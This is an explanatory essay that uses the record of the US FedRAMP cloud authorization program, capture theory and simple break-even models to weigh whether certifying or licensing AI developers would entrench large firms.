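# Does certifying AI entrench large firms? The evidence from US government cloud authorization

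## How the US government certifies cloud services

The US government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security requirements for the cloud services federal agencies use and checks that providers meet them. A cloud service is computing that a customer rents over a network instead of owning. It can be bare servers and storage, a platform for building software, or a finished application such as email. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, founded the program in December 2011. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, runs it.

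Some policymakers and researchers want governments or private bodies to certify or license AI models or the firms that develop them. Critics reply that this would protect the largest firms, which can most easily bear the cost. AI certification is too new to provide much evidence on that point, but FedRAMP has a longer record. Since 2012, cloud vendors of every size have had to deal with it to serve the federal government, a very large customer, and auditors, agencies and vendors have documented much of what happened.

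### Why agencies wanted a common review

Before FedRAMP, each agency typically ran its own security review of every computer system it acquired, even if another agency had already reviewed it. In *Cloud Computing*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, GSA official David McClure (2011) cited agency reports that put yearly spending on these reviews at $300 million. That sum covered all IT systems, not only cloud services, and McClure did not estimate how much of the work was duplication. He said agencies repeated reviews because the quality varied so much that they had little trust in one another's results.

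OMB responded with a single set of requirements. The founding memorandum, *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (VanRoekel, 2011), required agencies to use FedRAMP whenever they approved a cloud service. Steven VanRoekel, then the federal chief information officer, drew the requirements from a catalog of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, already maintained. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a restriction on who may open a file. Accredited private assessors would test every service against the same controls, and GSA would store the resulting documents centrally for any agency to consult. GSA's slogan for this was "do once, use many times", and it is usually called reuse.

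The founders expected the arrangement to help sellers as well as buyers. McClure told Congress that a shared review could save industry and government millions of dollars, since vendors would no longer undergo a similar assessment for each agency. By that reasoning, a shared review makes the federal market cheaper to enter, the opposite of what critics of certification predict.

### The parties and the impact levels

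The provider, the company that sells the cloud service, writes the security documentation, fixes the faults that reviewers find, and hires the assessor. The assessor is a private firm that FedRAMP recognizes as competent and independent; official documents long called it a third-party assessment organization, or 3PAO. The agency sponsor is the federal agency that agrees to take a service through its first authorization. A program office inside GSA writes the templates, checks finished packages, and runs the Marketplace, a public catalog of services. Until 2024, the Joint Authorization Board (JAB) sat above the program office. Its members were the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, and GSA. The board set the required controls and reviewed some services itself.

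How much a provider must do depends on the impact level of its service, which reflects the damage that would follow if someone disclosed the data, altered it or made it unavailable. The customer agency makes the final decision on the level. The Low and High examples below come from FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* (2022), its guide for cloud service providers, while the Moderate example is an illustration. The shares come from *Cloud Security* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, and cover the authorizations in use at 24 major agencies in April 2023.

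| Impact level | Damage from a breach | Example of data | Share of authorizations in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Usernames, passwords and email addresses for logging in to a simple application | 6.9% |
| Moderate | Serious: major operational damage, financial loss, or harm to people short of injury or death | Personnel files with salaries and home addresses | 75.8% |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Law enforcement, emergency service or health records | 17.3% |

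In 2026 FedRAMP replaced these levels with certification classes B, C and D and added an entry tier, Class A.

### The older process, step by step

Until 2024, a provider could seek authorization from the Joint Authorization Board (JAB) or through an agency sponsor. FedRAMP steered providers toward the board if many agencies might want their service, and toward a sponsor if the service was more specialized.

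On the JAB route, providers submitted business cases to compete for up to 12 places a year, which were open only to Moderate and High services. The board gave the most weight to demand across the government, and a provider had to show the equivalent of six customers. Existing federal, state and local customers all counted, as did messages from federal officials who expressed interest. A newcomer could therefore qualify in principle, though a firm that already sold to six agencies could meet the requirement with its existing customers.

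A chosen provider that did not already hold the label "FedRAMP Ready" had 60 days to earn it. The provider hired an assessor to make a preliminary check, and the program office reviewed the assessor's report, typically within two weeks. The label lapsed after a year and did not guarantee authorization.

The full assessment came next. The provider completed a system security plan, which described the required controls and how the service met them. The assessor wrote a test plan, tested the service and reported the weaknesses, and the provider wrote a schedule for fixing each one. The board received all of this as a single package and began its review with a meeting where the provider and the assessor had to answer detailed questions about the system's design. The board could stop the process at that point, generally because of a major flaw in the architecture. Otherwise, its reviewers worked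 through the package, the provider corrected what they objected to, and the board issued a provisional authorization. FedRAMP then expected the provider to sign up at least six agencies.

On the agency route, a provider first had to find a sponsor, which might be an agency it already had a contract with or one it met while bidding for work. The readiness check was optional here, but FedRAMP recommended it. FedRAMP also advised providers to start with a fully operational system and to assign at least a technical writer, a technical expert and a project manager to the job. The documents and tests were largely the same as on the JAB route, but the sponsor took the board's place. FedRAMP preferred the sponsor to review each document before the provider began the next, to catch errors before testing. The provider had to freeze development of the service while the assessor tested it.

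A senior official at the sponsoring agency then weighed the remaining risk and signed an authority to operate (ATO). The program office did a final check of the package, which typically took ten business days once it started, and listed the service as authorized. In practice, the sponsor did the first careful review for every agency that later used the service, and those agencies did not pay it for the work. FedRAMP has since opened a route that does not require a sponsor.

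After authorization, the provider had to deliver an inventory of its systems, a revised list of weaknesses and vulnerability scan results each month, according to FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Overview*. An assessor also examined the service again each year. For JAB services, the assessor ran new penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and rechecked the critical controls, covering the full set of controls over three years. The board reviewed the monthly material centrally for the services it had approved and could suspend or revoke an authorization. On the agency route, each customer agency did this itself, and the sponsor had no duty to monitor the service for the others. A service that lost its last agency customer could stay on the Marketplace, with a notice that no federal body was monitoring it.

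### FedRAMP's approval and an agency's own decision

Neither route entitled a provider to operate across the government. FedRAMP's approval means that a service has been assessed against the common requirements. An ATO is one agency's decision to accept the risk of using that service, and each agency must make its own. Even the JAB's provisional approval was, in FedRAMP's words, "not a risk acceptance". Reuse spared the second agency the testing. It read the existing package, judged whether the risk was acceptable for its own purposes and, if so, signed its own ATO. GAO counted 1,478 authorizations in use at the 24 agencies in April 2023, up from 926 in July 2019. With about 300 authorized services at the time, that is roughly five uses per service, so the program at least partly fulfilled its central promise of reuse.

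FedRAMP now calls its own approval a certification because the two approvals had confusingly similar names, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

### The legal framework since 2022

For its first eleven years the program rested on VanRoekel's 2011 memorandum alone. In December 2022 Congress passed the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which wrote the program into law, created a FedRAMP Board to replace the JAB, and required agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate for their own ATO. In July 2024 OMB rescinded the 2011 memorandum and replaced it with M-24-15. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), as the new memorandum is titled, ordered more automation, a far larger Marketplace and additional routes to approval. In June 2026 FedRAMP published its Consolidated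 Rules for 2026, which gather the scattered requirements into one ruleset and open a new kind of approval, called 20x, to providers in general.

Despite the presumption in the 2022 Act, the head of an agency may still require extra security where there is a "demonstrable need", under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*. An agency that finds a package seriously deficient must record its reasons. The Act expires in December 2027, five years after its passage, unless Congress renews it. A lapse would not necessarily end the program, because OMB ran it without a statute before the Act.

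The 2026 rules temporarily keep the older kind of approval, Rev5. Under FedRAMP's current definitions (2026), Rev5 relies mainly on documented plans as evidence, while 20x relies mainly on measured outcomes. FedRAMP will stop accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). AI companies are already among the applicants. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, was the first to complete the full 20x process at Class C, the successor to Moderate.

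### Certificate, procurement gate and license

A certificate is a statement that a product met a standard when someone checked it. Buyers can choose whether to require one. A procurement gate is a requirement that applies only to sales to one buyer, here the federal government. Under a licensing rule, a firm needs permission to sell or deploy its product at all.

FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and federal policy limits agencies' use of services without its certificate. A cloud firm that never seeks approval can still sell to banks, hospitals and state governments. Even in the federal market, Young's memorandum lets an agency make FedRAMP approval a condition of winning a contract only if enough vendors hold it for real competition, or if a legal exception to the competition rules applies. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that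 in July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that vendors need no existing certification to win its cloud contracts. They can go through the review after winning the work. Enforcement has also been weak. Nine agencies told OMB that in the first quarter of fiscal year 2023 they were using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized, and GAO attributed this partly to OMB's poor monitoring.

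A provider that cannot afford FedRAMP loses one very large customer, the federal government, while an AI developer that cannot get a license loses its whole market. The same fixed cost would probably hurt a small firm more under licensing, since the firm could not avoid it by selling elsewhere. Because FedRAMP is voluntary, the cloud evidence is also harder to interpret. A small company may be missing from the Marketplace because of the cost or because it never wanted federal customers.

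### What would count as entrenchment

Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that established firms get from a certification rule rather than from better products. Large firms can do well under such a rule without being entrenched by it, so the evidence has to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of size.

The clearest sign that certification entrenches large firms would be a fall in the number of new firms reaching federal customers, or a number that stays low while many new firms enter the commercial market. Congress considered this possibility in 2022, when it asked GAO to report on the particular costs that small cloud companies face and gave a new advisory committee the task of finding ways to increase authorizations of small businesses' services.

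If established providers gained share faster in the federal cloud market than outside it, that would also suggest that the FedRAMP requirement entrenches them. Growth in their federal share alone would not be enough, because large cloud providers have advantages of scale, and the biggest have also grown among private customers who don't require FedRAMP approval.

Finally, incumbents may become impossible to replace. An agency might keep a provider with poor security or high prices because no approved alternative exists, or because switching would require a new security review as well as a new contract. Reusing authorizations across agencies can make this worse, since an authorized firm spreads the cost over each additional agency, while a challenger must pay the full cost before its first sale. Good evidence of this problem would be cases in which reviewers found serious faults in a service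 and the government kept using it because it had no alternative.

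## The case that certification protects large firms

The current dispute over AI licensing took shape on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government license the development and release of AI models above some threshold of capability. The official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that he also asked for a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses, and for tests that a model must pass before release.

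Altman anticipated this objection and wanted a threshold, defined by computing power or preferably by capability, that would exempt start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers from the strictest rules. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also supported an agency, called the danger regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. He feared rules so heavy that "only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley thought federal agencies usually end up captured and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead.

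Many commentators saw the proposal as an attempt at regulatory capture. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote the next day that a license requirement looked like a good way to "dig and fill a moat with crocodiles". A moat, in business, is whatever protects a firm's profits from competitors. Gans added that antitrust law would offer no remedy, because the government would be imposing the barrier. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* connected the testimony to a leaked Google memo, which had warned that large AI companies had no moat against free open-source models. A writer at the economics site Econlib argued that OpenAI could either keep its profits up through costly innovation or cut the number of new competitors "by government fiat".

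### The argument since 2024

From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. Drawing on that experience, he called a license "an anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment" in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He wrote that commercial licensing had created near-monopolies, and that broadcasters had then used their economic power to gain political power and weaken the public duties attached to their licenses, such as fairness and a diversity of voices.

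The comparison with spectrum licensing is weaker than it looks. A spectrum license has to exclude somebody because two stations cannot broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, but a regulator could certify every AI developer that passes. Wheeler himself noted that AI models are not scarce in the way airwaves are, though he took this to mean that people could evade licensing by using free models. He objected that licensing would cover only a few large developers and give them a privilege, but he still wanted behavioral standards and a new federal agency to enforce them.

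In 2026 critics turned the accusation on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold. It also called for the government to have the power to block releases that posed unacceptable risks in four areas, including biological weapons and cybersecurity. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, has repeatedly called Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) summarizes the charge: the company uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, warned in September that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting could produce an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market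 Control?* (2026). He would presumably profit from an oligopoly that included Anthropic, so it is hard to attribute his warning to self-interest.

Most of these critics object to licensing, but some of their reasoning also applies, less strongly, to a procurement requirement such as FedRAMP. Their arguments combine five mechanisms, which do not all depend on the same facts.

### A fixed cost spread over fewer sales

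Much of the cost of a review does not depend on how much the applicant sells. The free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, published the week of the 2023 hearing, that such costs discourage entrepreneurs from entering and so increase consolidation. Kahn, who favors regulating AI, concedes that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do.

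A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a firm pays an upfront cost *F* to get its service certified and then has a chance *p* of winning a federal contract. If it wins, it earns yearly revenue *R* for *T* years at a gross margin *g*, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. It also pays *m* a year to keep the certificate. If it loses, it has spent *F* for nothing and lets the certificate lapse. Its expected profit is

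*pT*(*gR* − *m*) − *F*,

and setting this to zero gives the yearly revenue at which it breaks even:

*R* = (*F*/(*pT*) + *m*)/*g*.

In an illustrative case with *F* = $2 million, *m* = $0.5 million, *g* = 0.7 and *T* = 5, an established supplier with a 90% chance of winning breaks even on a contract worth about $1.35 million a year. A newcomer with a 30% chance needs about $2.62 million, almost twice as much, although it pays the same fees and may have an equally good product. A contract worth $2 million a year would therefore attract the established supplier but not the newcomer.

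A firm that already holds a certificate has paid *F*, so its threshold for a first contract falls to *m*/*g*, or about $0.71 million. Further contracts need not cover even the upkeep, so the firm can bid low for them.

In this model, the newcomer is at a disadvantage because it must pay before it knows whether it has won. Where the review can happen after the contract is awarded, as at the Department of Veterans Affairs, a firm pays *F* only if it wins, so *p* drops out of the formula and both firms break even at about $1.29 million. But the newcomer would gain little in practice if the agency still preferred bidders that were already certified.

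### Delay before revenue

A young company also has to survive until the first payment arrives. In *FedRAMP Is filtering out innovation, not just risk*, a June 2026 opinion piece in the trade publication Washington Technology, Irina Denisenko puts the traditional FedRAMP process at 12 to 18 months. During that time, engineers write documentation instead of improving the product, and interested agencies drift away. A start-up in its second major round of venture funding must either pay for up to 18 months of compliance work with no guarantee of revenue or give up on federal customers. She writes that most give up, so agencies never see their products.

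Denisenko accepts that agencies cannot take risks on unverified systems, but she objects that FedRAMP is both a security filter, which removes unsafe products, and a "capitalization filter", which removes firms that cannot afford to wait. The second filter removes even a safe product if the company behind it is poorly funded. She also claims that a program manager comparing two products will nearly always choose the authorized one, even if the other is technically better. If so, certification raises the established firm's chance of winning and lowers the newcomer's, which widens the gap in the break-even model.

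Denisenko is the chief executive of Knox Systems, which sells hosting for software companies that need FedRAMP approval. Her company gains when vendors believe the ordinary route is too slow for them, and the first remedy she lists, "platform-based authorization", is close to what Knox sells. She also does not say how many firms walked away. Her article explains the mechanism clearly but is poor evidence of how large the effect is.

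Her claim about the direction of the effect holds in the model. Suppose a product has a useful life of five years from the day the firm applies, and the review takes up 18 months of that time. The other illustrative numbers stay the same.

| Chance of winning | Break-even revenue with no delay | Break-even revenue after an 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.35 million a year | $1.62 million a year |
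| 30% | $2.62 million a year | $3.44 million a year |

The same delay adds about $0.27 million to the established firm's threshold and $0.82 million to the newcomer's. The model also leaves out the cost of financing, which is usually higher for a start-up funded by venture capital than for a company that can pay from its profits.

Gans thought that delay would change who owns successful start-ups. A start-up that needed a license could apply on its own or sell itself to a firm that already had one. Because applying is slow and uncertain, the buyer could get a good price. He compared this to the drug industry, where biotechnology firms often sell themselves to large pharmaceutical companies instead of seeking federal approval alone. Drug trials cost far more than a security review, so the pressure to sell would probably be weaker in cloud software. But it could be strong for an AI developer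 if a license took a year and rivals released new models every few months.

### Discretion over who goes first

When reviewers have more applicants than they can handle, someone has to decide who goes first. FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board ranked applicants mainly by government-wide demand, which favored services that several agencies already used. An agency sponsor also had more reason to spend staff time on a product it already relied on than on one it had never tried. Neither choice was improper, and the board was trying to get the most use out of scarce reviewers, but both helped firms that already had government customers. Sacks predicts the same congestion for AI, with "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

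Political favor could also decide the order in which firms are approved. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that officials with the power to approve AI models will tend to punish companies they dislike. Londoño's main example is Anthropic. A June 2026 executive order had set up a voluntary evaluation of advanced models. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found this too complex to enforce and shut the models down for weeks, until it got the controls lifted through private negotiations with the White House. Londoño calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". He thinks it is worse in some ways than formal licensing, because a process set by Congress would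 have to include public reasons and appeals.

Anthropic, the company harmed here, was one of the largest AI developers, so the episode is better evidence that discretion is dangerous to firms in general than that it favors large ones. Still, Anthropic could negotiate directly with the White House, and a developer with 20 employees might not have got a meeting.

### Rules shaped by the firms that know them best

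The classic statement of this concern is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the economist George Stigler. He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves, and that it mainly serves their interests. A favorable rule gives a few firms good reason to lobby for it, while the losses are spread across millions of consumers who each lose too little to organize against it. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use the state to keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline into the market since its creation in 1938. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson cited the board's record to argue against AI regulation, noting that it never approved a new trunk carrier, meaning a major long-distance airline, in 40 years.

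Firms can shape rules without corruption. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, warned that AI companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked its own scientists. Such an agency has to ask the leading companies what a sensible test is, and they are likely to suggest the tests they already run. Gans expected start-ups to face license criteria that incumbents had influenced in this way.

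OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since begun work on their own standards body, modeled on FINRA, the industry-run organization that regulates US brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed the work, The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) relays press reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight of the body, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. How the body would enforce its standards is still unclear. But if customers or insurers began to require its approval, three of the largest developers would have set the terms on which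 their competitors could sell.

FedRAMP is less open to this charge because its requirements came from a federal catalog of controls, not from cloud companies. Even so, they suit some firms better than others. Denisenko describes vendors who discover during the assessment that design choices from years earlier do not meet the requirements. Many commercial products separate customers' data with controls inside a shared database, and the vendor may never have needed independent proof that these controls work. Such products also depend on dozens of outside services for tasks such as logging and error tracking. Any service that receives federal data needs its own authorization, or the vendor must remove it from the reviewed system. A company that has sold to the government for years has already done this work. The rule on outside services also steers certified vendors toward certified suppliers.

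### Raising rivals' costs

A company might welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). When a rival's costs rise, it sells less or charges more, and the market price rises. The firm behind the measure gains if the price rises by more than the measure adds to its own cost per unit. It does not have to drive the rival out of business or take losses first, as it would in a price war. One of their examples was a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

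Suppose a large company makes $2 on each unit it sells. A certification rule adds 10 cents to its cost per unit and $1 to a smaller rival's, because the rival has fewer units to spread the expense over. If the market price then rises by 50 cents, the large company makes $2.40 a unit, and its total profit rises unless it loses a sixth or more of its sales.

This makes the suspicious reading of Altman's testimony at least coherent. OpenAI would have paid for licenses and audits, but it could have gained more if the same rules had made free open-source models harder to release. That gain depends on the price rising, though. If several large firms are certified and compete hard, the price may hardly move, and each firm bears the cost itself.

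### Large firms that oppose the rules

Large firms often do not want certification, though they should if it protects them. At the 2023 hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery told senators that she did not think AI needed a new agency, although she allowed that some tools might need a license. Altman had changed position by May 2025, when he gave testimony that Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. According to a news account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he called mandatory vetting before release "disastrous" for the industry. Executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave joined him in urging a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*.

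This is good evidence against the cruder claim that safety rules always exist because large firms wanted them. Stigler himself accepted that some regulation plainly harms the industry it covers. Salop and Scheffman's condition suggests that a large firm will oppose a rule if it loses more than it gains from its rivals' trouble, as a leading AI company might if it had to hold back a new model for months. But a rule that every firm dislikes can still hurt small firms more. Ten large companies might lobby against a $2 million review, lose, pay for it easily, and find a few years later that fewer start-ups are bidding against them. Large firms' support for a rule, or opposition to it, is therefore a poor guide to its effect on competition.

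Amodei answers the charge of capture more directly. Kahn quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Such an exemption removes the fixed cost for the smallest firms, the ones harmed most in the break-even model. Americans for Prosperity objects that it gives a promising start-up a reason to stay below the line, so the barrier moves to the point where the start-up would begin to challenge the leaders. How much that matters depends on the burden the rule imposes at the threshold. A developer that spends $500 million on training a model will not stop growing to avoid a $2 million review, but it might if the review delayed every release by a year.

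## The case that certification is worth its cost and can be repaired

Defenders of certification can accept that a review costs a small firm more, relative to its sales, than a large one. They argue that someone would have to check the product anyway, and that a program can change the rules that cause the heaviest burdens.

### One review or many

Without a shared review, a vendor would face a separate one at each agency, as it did before FedRAMP. The fair comparison for a small vendor is therefore between FedRAMP and those separate reviews.

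Whether a shared review is cheaper for a vendor than separate ones depends on how many agencies buy. Suppose, for illustration, that each separate review costs the vendor $400,000. A shared review costs $2 million, because it has to satisfy every agency, plus $50,000 for each agency that relies on it. With two agency customers, the vendor pays $0.8 million for separate reviews or $2.1 million for a shared one. With ten, it pays $4 million for separate reviews or $2.5 million for a shared one. The shared review becomes cheaper at the sixth customer.

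The Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 2022 to advise GSA on FedRAMP, took a similar view. In a November 2023 letter, included in the committee's *Annual Report to Congress and the General Services Administration (GSA) Administrator* (2024), members wrote that small businesses benefit mainly from wider use and repeat sales, and less from particular improvements to the procedure. GAO's counts imply about five uses per authorized service. A small vendor's service probably has fewer, so the saving is uncertain for the firms that critics worry about most.

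One committee member noted that FedRAMP's review covers only about two thirds of the controls an agency needs for its own authorization to operate, and that the agency must evaluate the rest itself.

### What a certificate can prove

Officials cannot tell whether a cloud service is secure by trying it out, so they rely on the vendor's reputation. Suppose they believe that 5% of well-known vendors and 25% of unknown ones have a serious hidden fault, and that such a fault would cost the agency $2 million. An unknown vendor's product then has to be cheaper or better by $400,000 to win. If a certification review finds most of the faults and leaves 4% of vendors in each group with one, the unknown vendor no longer needs that advantage. A well-known vendor gains much less from the same certificate because buyers already trusted it.

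*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a 2023 Stanford essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, points out that licensing surgeons has the same logic, because patients cannot easily judge beforehand who will operate safely. But the argument works only if the review finds faults. If it mostly checks documents, an unknown firm has paid for permission to bid and has proved little about its product.

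Buyers also bear only part of the harm when nobody checks a service's security. If a service leaks personnel files, the employees whose addresses and salaries become public suffer most, and the vendor may pay little. Vendors then have too little reason to spend money on security, and those that skimp can undercut the rest on price. This is a good reason to require some check, but a check could prevent more damage than it costs and still entrench the largest firms.

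The evidence from occupational licensing is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite studies in which service improved after states began to license health occupations, and others in which stricter requirements brought diminishing gains in quality. This suggests it is more useful to ask how much review is worth having than whether to have any.

### FedRAMP's claim to level the field

FedRAMP (2018) reported in a January post that more than 30% of its cloud providers were small businesses and that its staff had talked to more than 40 such firms. Those that had completed the process said that authorization "levels the playing field" in procurement, because some agencies require it when vendors compete for a contract. They also said that the discipline of the process could improve security in products FedRAMP never reviewed.

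The same firms said that winning and keeping an authorization took proportionally more of a small company's resources. They needed specialized skills and had to pay an assessor, so employees often did several jobs at once. Small companies partly made up for this by moving faster, since they have fewer layers of management to consult.

The post shows that small firms could get through and that some found it worthwhile, but not that the program helped small firms as a group, because the interviews left out firms that had given up or never applied. The 30% is a share of companies, not of sales, and the post's definition of a small firm could include one with $35 million in yearly sales. FedRAMP also did not give the share of small firms in the commercial cloud market, which would be the natural comparison.

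The claim about the playing field is also partly circular, because authorization helped these firms in bids where agencies required it. It let them compete on equal terms with larger certified firms, but it also gave them an advantage over equally small firms that could not afford it.

### Rules only for the most capable AI models

An AI regulator could spare small developers the fixed cost by exempting them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed special rules for "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The paper was written by researchers from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The first filter would be a very large amount of computing power used in training, and regulators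 would refine it as they learned which models were dangerous.

Licensing came last in their plan. Governments would first support the writing of safety standards and require developers to report on their work. Voluntary certification could help, but they expected that governments would also need an authority that could punish violations. They thought a license was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker tools looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could impose an excessive burden.

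If licensing became necessary, it might have to cover development as well as release, since thieves can steal a model before release and developers use models internally. A developer would then need adequate security and a risk assessment before a large training run. The paper suggested subsidies to help smaller organizations comply. It also acknowledged that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that officials who know less than the industry are easier to capture. Its remedies included rulemaking open to many interest groups and a waiting period before people move between the regulator and the companies.

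The exemption is less secure because, by the paper's own account, other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one or two years. If a cheaper model later has the same dangerous abilities, the regulator must either leave it exempt, which defeats the purpose of the rules, or extend them to smaller developers. Guha and colleagues also warned that small models were catching up with large ones and that a compute threshold could miss them. An exemption by size therefore works well only while smaller models are less dangerous.

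Altman, who once supported the proposal, has since turned against mandatory vetting, while Amodei now wants a compute threshold and outside tests. Amodei would also let officials block releases. This power is narrower than a license for every release, because officials would need a reason to stop a model, while a licensing agency could stop one by not answering the application. It could still cause long delays if there were too few testers.

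### Exclusion as a design choice

Any credible certification scheme has to test the product and make the vendor fix serious faults, and both cost money. Other burdens come from how a particular program works, and FedRAMP's advisory committee has spent much of its time on those. The committee has up to 15 members from agencies, cloud companies and at least one assessment firm. Its industry members have included employees of Google, the data company Databricks and the assessor Schellman, so some members have a commercial interest in how FedRAMP changes.

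In February 2024 the committee concluded that the authorization process was full of slow manual tasks and could not keep up with demand. It recommended that FedRAMP:

- accept evidence that a provider had already produced for other standards, and let it rely on controls that another reviewed service supplied;
- design an assessment for finished applications, which have less to review than the platforms beneath them;
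- handle monitoring centrally, and replace documents with data that software can read.

GSA says it incorporated these recommendations into FedRAMP's roadmap.

The requirement for an agency sponsor was the clearest case of a barrier created by design. As one member put it, agencies want a service that FedRAMP has approved, but FedRAMP cannot approve it until an agency uses it. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024), FedRAMP said in August 2024 that it would approve a limited number of services that the Joint Authorization Board had prioritized but that had no agency partner. A month later, it told at least one of these providers that sponsorship was still the only way in. The board had already judged these services worth reviewing, so the sponsorship rule was keeping them out.

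The Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee (FSCAC)'s working draft from October 2024, *2024 FedRAMP Recommendations to the GSA Administrator*, went further. It proposed approval in stages, so that vendors could start selling earlier, and a threshold below which small services would need no authorization. It also suggested grants or cost-sharing for small businesses. The committee's later draft, *Recommendations for FSCAC's 2024 priorities*, added an upfront fee that would pay for a central review and remove the need for a sponsor. It set goals of cutting the time to authorization by 30% and small firms' costs by at least 25%.

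Even the second goal would leave a large gap between newcomers and established suppliers. In the break-even model, cutting the upfront cost by a quarter lowers the contract size a newcomer needs from $2.62 million a year to $2.14 million, and the size an established firm needs from $1.35 million to $1.19 million. The newcomer still needs a contract about 1.8 times as large, mainly because it pays before it knows whether it will win one. Staged approval addresses that problem more directly than cheaper paperwork.

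Members were also unsure they had found the right causes. Branko Bokan of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said they had little information on actual barriers and no details of where the money and time went. Bill Hunt of the Securities and Exchange Commission blamed a shortage of assessors. Marci Womack, who works for an assessor, disagreed and blamed "phantom requirements" that appear only at the end. According to GSA's minutes, a federal official who spoke at a 2024 meeting sided with Hunt and said assessors were often too busy for new clients.

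Some repairs conflict with the reasons for the original design. Providers need a sponsor partly because an agency has to accept the risk. In 2023 the committee objected that letting the program office accept it would conflict with federal law, but by late 2024 one member wanted agencies to treat that office as the central authority for new services. Another proposal would let small providers build on controls that Amazon, Microsoft or Google had already gotten certified. That would probably reduce the small providers' costs, but it would also give them another reason to rent from the largest cloud companies.

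The burden continues after approval. According to minutes GSA published of an August 2025 meeting, committee members called the monthly schedule of known weaknesses an expensive exercise with minimal value. They said it drew security staff away from faults that attackers could exploit. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, asked whether he could seek public comment on a replacement before the committee voted, and nobody objected. If the members are right, a lighter requirement could both reduce costs and improve security.

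### What regulators can realistically do

Guha and colleagues are less optimistic, supporting some oversight but doubting most of the ways to provide it. They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and asked whether the technical methods for each existed and whether an agency could run it.

Disclosure rules fail when nobody can reliably produce the required information. For example, a law might require a hidden mark in AI-written text, but experts dispute whether such marks work. Registration needs criteria that reflect risk, and it could burden the independent researchers who supply much of what the public knows about AI models. Burdensome registration would also favor large organizations.

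These problems are worse for licensing. A regulator can design a crash test because it knows how cars crash, but it cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. It also has to decide which updates require a new license, and developers update models constantly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to let medical device makers plan some updates in advance under the original approval. But speed alone is a poor measure of reform, as the FDA's drug reviews show. The median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on weaker evidence.

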